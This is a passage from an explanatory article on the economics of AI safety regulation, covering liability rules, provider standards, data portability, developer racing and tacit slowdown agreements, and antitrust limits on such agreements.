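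Tsoy also considers a standard for the provider alone. If the provider had to collect 4,900 data points instead of 2,500, its data would be worth 70 to each firm. Each firm would then collect 30 itself, and the total would stay at 100. The products would be no safer, but the industry would avoid some duplicated work. Safety would improve only if the provider's data became worth more than 100. In both cases, a very strict standard can also backfire by making AI unprofitable for the firms or driving the provider out of the market.

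### Making developers pay for harm

Under a liability rule, the developer chooses its own safety measures but pays if something goes wrong. Choi and colleagues calculate how much it should pay in their model of release timing. As before, λ is the chance that a technology is unsafe. A safe technology earns the firm 1 and brings consumers a gain of C. An unsafe one costs the firm L, here its liability for an accident, and does total harm of D.

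A firm with only one chance to release the technology, and no way to test it, expects to earn

(1 − λ) − λL

while society as a whole expects to gain

(1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD

The firm makes the right decision for society if these two amounts always have the same sign. This happens when

L = D/(1 + C)

because society's expected gain is then exactly 1 + C times the firm's. The same is true if the firm can test the technology first and release it later, so the rule also corrects a single firm's timing.

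Suppose an accident does harm of 6 and consumers gain 4 for every 1 of profit. The rule then sets liability at 6/5 = 1.2. The firm releases an untested technology if the chance that it is unsafe is below 45%, which is also the best cut-off for society. If the firm had to pay for the full harm of 6, it would release only below 14%, because it would bear all of the harm while keeping only a fifth of the benefit. Full compensation would keep some useful products off the market. Under the rule, however, victims would recover only a fifth of their losses unless someone else compensated them.

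### Why liability doesn't stop the race

The earlier example of a race to release also had a liability of 1.2, which is the right amount under this rule if the harm is 6 and consumers gain 4. The two firms still released early when the first mover kept 80% of the market, even though waiting would have been better for them jointly and for society.

The rule aligns the firms' joint profit with social welfare, but each firm also cares about its own share of that profit. When a firm gains market share by releasing first, its rival loses the same share. The formula omits this gain because it adds nothing to joint profit or social welfare, but the gain is enough to make each firm release early.

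Higher liability could stop the race. Under Choi and colleagues' formulas, with the chance of an unsafe technology at 50% and the other numbers from that example, each firm prefers to wait whatever its rival does once liability exceeds 1.45. But the right amount would depend on the strength of the first-mover advantage, which is hard to measure. Liability that high would also make a firm without a rival too cautious, releasing an untested technology only if the risk was below 41%.

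Choi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the first-mover advantage as well. With liability at 1.2, each firm prefers to wait if the first mover keeps less than about 63% of the market. Choi and colleagues think rules based on a technology's risk, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be justified where governments can't reduce the advantage enough.

Liability works better on safety investment once the firms are selling. In the worked duopoly, suppose each firm must pay for half of the harm its users cause to outsiders. With H = 1, each extra unit of safety saves the firm 0.5 per user in damages. This affects its investment as if each user would pay 0.5 more for that unit, so w effectively rises from 1 to 1.5 and average investment rises from 0.333 to 0.5.

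If the firms had to pay for all the harm, the leader would win every user and invest 2, the level a planner would choose in this example. The follower couldn't compete, because it would pay more in damages per user. Strict liability can therefore concentrate the market, as a strict minimum standard can.

### Harm that exceeds a company's assets

A developer that owes 1.2 after an accident but has only 0.6 can't pay the rest, so it treats the accident as a loss of 0.6. It would then release an untested technology with up to a 62.5% chance of being unsafe, rather than up to 45%. In the race example, an untested release would become profitable on average, so even a single owner of both firms would release early.

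Limited assets weaken liability most for the worst accidents. Suppose a company's assets cover only a tenth of the harm that a failure would do to outsiders. In the worked duopoly, an extra unit of safety then saves the company only 0.1 per user in damages, and average investment rises from 0.333 to 0.367. Raising the legal damages wouldn't help, because the company couldn't pay them.

A start-up also has fewer assets to lose than an established developer, so liability can in practice hold the follower to a looser standard. Expected future profits partly offset this, because the start-up would lose them too if it went bankrupt. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged careless developers more, but insurers also have limited assets and little past experience on which to base premiums for rare AI disasters.

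It may be hard to decide who should pay for accidents when two companies have worked on a product. Tsoy finds that the results are similar whether the provider of a model is liable or only the firms that use it are. Tsoy also compares fines with subsidies for safety work. Both can raise investment, but fines reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies need public money.

### Letting users take their data with them

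Portability rules reduce the leader's advantage by letting users move their chat histories, settings and connected services to a rival. If such a rule halves the part of the leader's installed base that still makes its product more attractive to new users, b falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and the value of leading also halves, from 0.533 to 0.267.

Once the leader is established, portability slightly lowers safety for the average user. The leader's share falls from 65% to 57.5%, so the leader invests less in safety and the follower invests more.

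| Installed base b | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Average across new users | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.363 | 1.09 |
| 0.35 | 0.383 | 0.283 | 0.341 | 1.02 |

The firms' average investment stays at 0.333, but more users now choose the less safe product. The average user loses safety they value at about 0.02 but pays about 0.07 less.

Before the lead is settled, portability raises safety. In the earlier race, where an extra 0.1 units of safety lowers a firm's chance of releasing first by 3.6 percentage points, each firm chooses 0.165 units of safety. Halving the installed base that the winner gains raises this to 0.249. This gain is almost four times as large as the loss after the lead is settled. With these numbers, portability raises average safety if developers make more than about a fifth of their safety decisions while competing for the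 lead.

Portability also makes a race to release less certain. In the worked duopoly, it lowers the leader's share of the firms' combined profit from 78% to 65%. If that share is used as the first-mover advantage in Choi and colleagues' example, the firms are certain to race at 78% but not at 65%. At 65%, they would still race if each expected the other to, because the share would have to be slightly lower for waiting to always be better.

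These effects are probably smaller in practice, since today's chatbots seem to have weaker network effects than the duopoly in the worked example. A right to move data also would not reduce advantages that come from computing contracts or from access to users through other products. It creates a security risk, because a file with years of someone's conversations is valuable to a thief.

Still, portability can protect users in a way the worked duopoly example leaves out. If a developer becomes careless after locking in its customers, customers who can easily move their data elsewhere can leave when they notice.

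Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open models as another way to reduce the first-mover advantage, because open models give users a cheaper alternative to the leader's product. They also suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, which could make AI systems less alike and reduce the temptation to race. These aims can conflict, because if many companies built on the same open model, their products would become more alike and might share its flaws.

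### When rivals can slow down without a contract

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh model two racing firms to show when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

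In this model, a firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival develops at full speed. Safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed (g stood for something else in the earlier race for the lead).

In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. Two limits then determine what can happen:

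(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. The limits are then 5% and 10% a year.

The lower limit is the 5% from the earlier example. Below that, both firms earn more by racing, and no promise to keep pace with safety research would last, because a firm that broke it and raced forever would be better off whatever its rival did.

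The upper limit concerns a leader whose rival is racing. The leader can keep development safe for a while by slowing down until the rival catches up, but it gives up profit growth of 10% a year by doing so. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 10%, and above that level constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the two limits, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research. Both prefer the second outcome, but neither can bring it about alone. They can sustain this outcome by each keeping to the safe speed as long as the other does and threatening to race forever if the other breaks away. The threat is credible because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races. At these levels of risk, an agreement can hold without a court to enforce it, provided each firm expects the other to show restraint. Public statements or talks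 could help create that expectation.

### Why hidden progress undermines restraint

The threat works only if a firm finds out when its rival speeds up. Developers often use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that discovers its rival has secretly raced can start racing too, but it can't catch up, so the rival keeps its extra profit until a disaster happens.

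When the yearly risk is higher, restraint can survive a longer delay in finding out that a rival has broken it, because each firm has more to lose from starting a race. With the same growth rates, and firms that discount future profits at 20% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about 17 months at a risk of 6% and more than five years at 8%. The length of the delay makes no difference below the 5% limit, where restraint is impossible, or above 10%, where it is always possible.

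These times would be much shorter in a fast-moving market. If profit growth, risk and the discount rate were all five times as high, the 17 months would shrink to about three and a half. A developer could then make restraint impossible by using a new model internally for half a year before anyone outside knew about it.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest embedding evaluators, such as METR, within companies to follow their research. Such an evaluator can shorten the delay without publishing the company's technical methods, but only if it sees the most advanced work and rivals trust its reports.

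The model has only two firms. If a third developer kept racing, a pause by the other two would reduce the risk only until the third overtook them. The two would then have less reason to continue the pause.

### Agreements that antitrust law may forbid

A joint slowdown is also an agreement between competitors to hold back better products, and agreements that restrict competition are generally suspect under antitrust law. A safety argument may not be enough to defend one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that arguments for exempting an industry from competition should be made to Congress.

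Agreements between rivals deserve suspicion because rivals can also agree to be less safe. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. Cleaner exhaust mostly benefited people other than the buyer, so a carmaker that held back lost few customers as long as its rivals did the same.

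Firms in the worked duopoly example face the same temptation. When they agree on safety but still compete on price, the leader cuts safety to 0.2 and the follower cuts it to zero.

An agreement between rivals about timing can improve safety. In Choi and colleagues' example with perfect tests, two firms that agree to wait raise their joint profit and prevent every accident. A competition authority would therefore need to distinguish agreements to test for longer from agreements to test less. This is easier if the agreement sets a minimum that each firm may exceed, leaves prices alone, and lets outsiders check the results.

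A government could also require the same tests from every developer, so they wouldn't need a private agreement. But Fudenberg and Koh note critics' concern that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The worked duopoly partly supports this concern, since a standard that the leader can easily afford may drive the follower out of the market.
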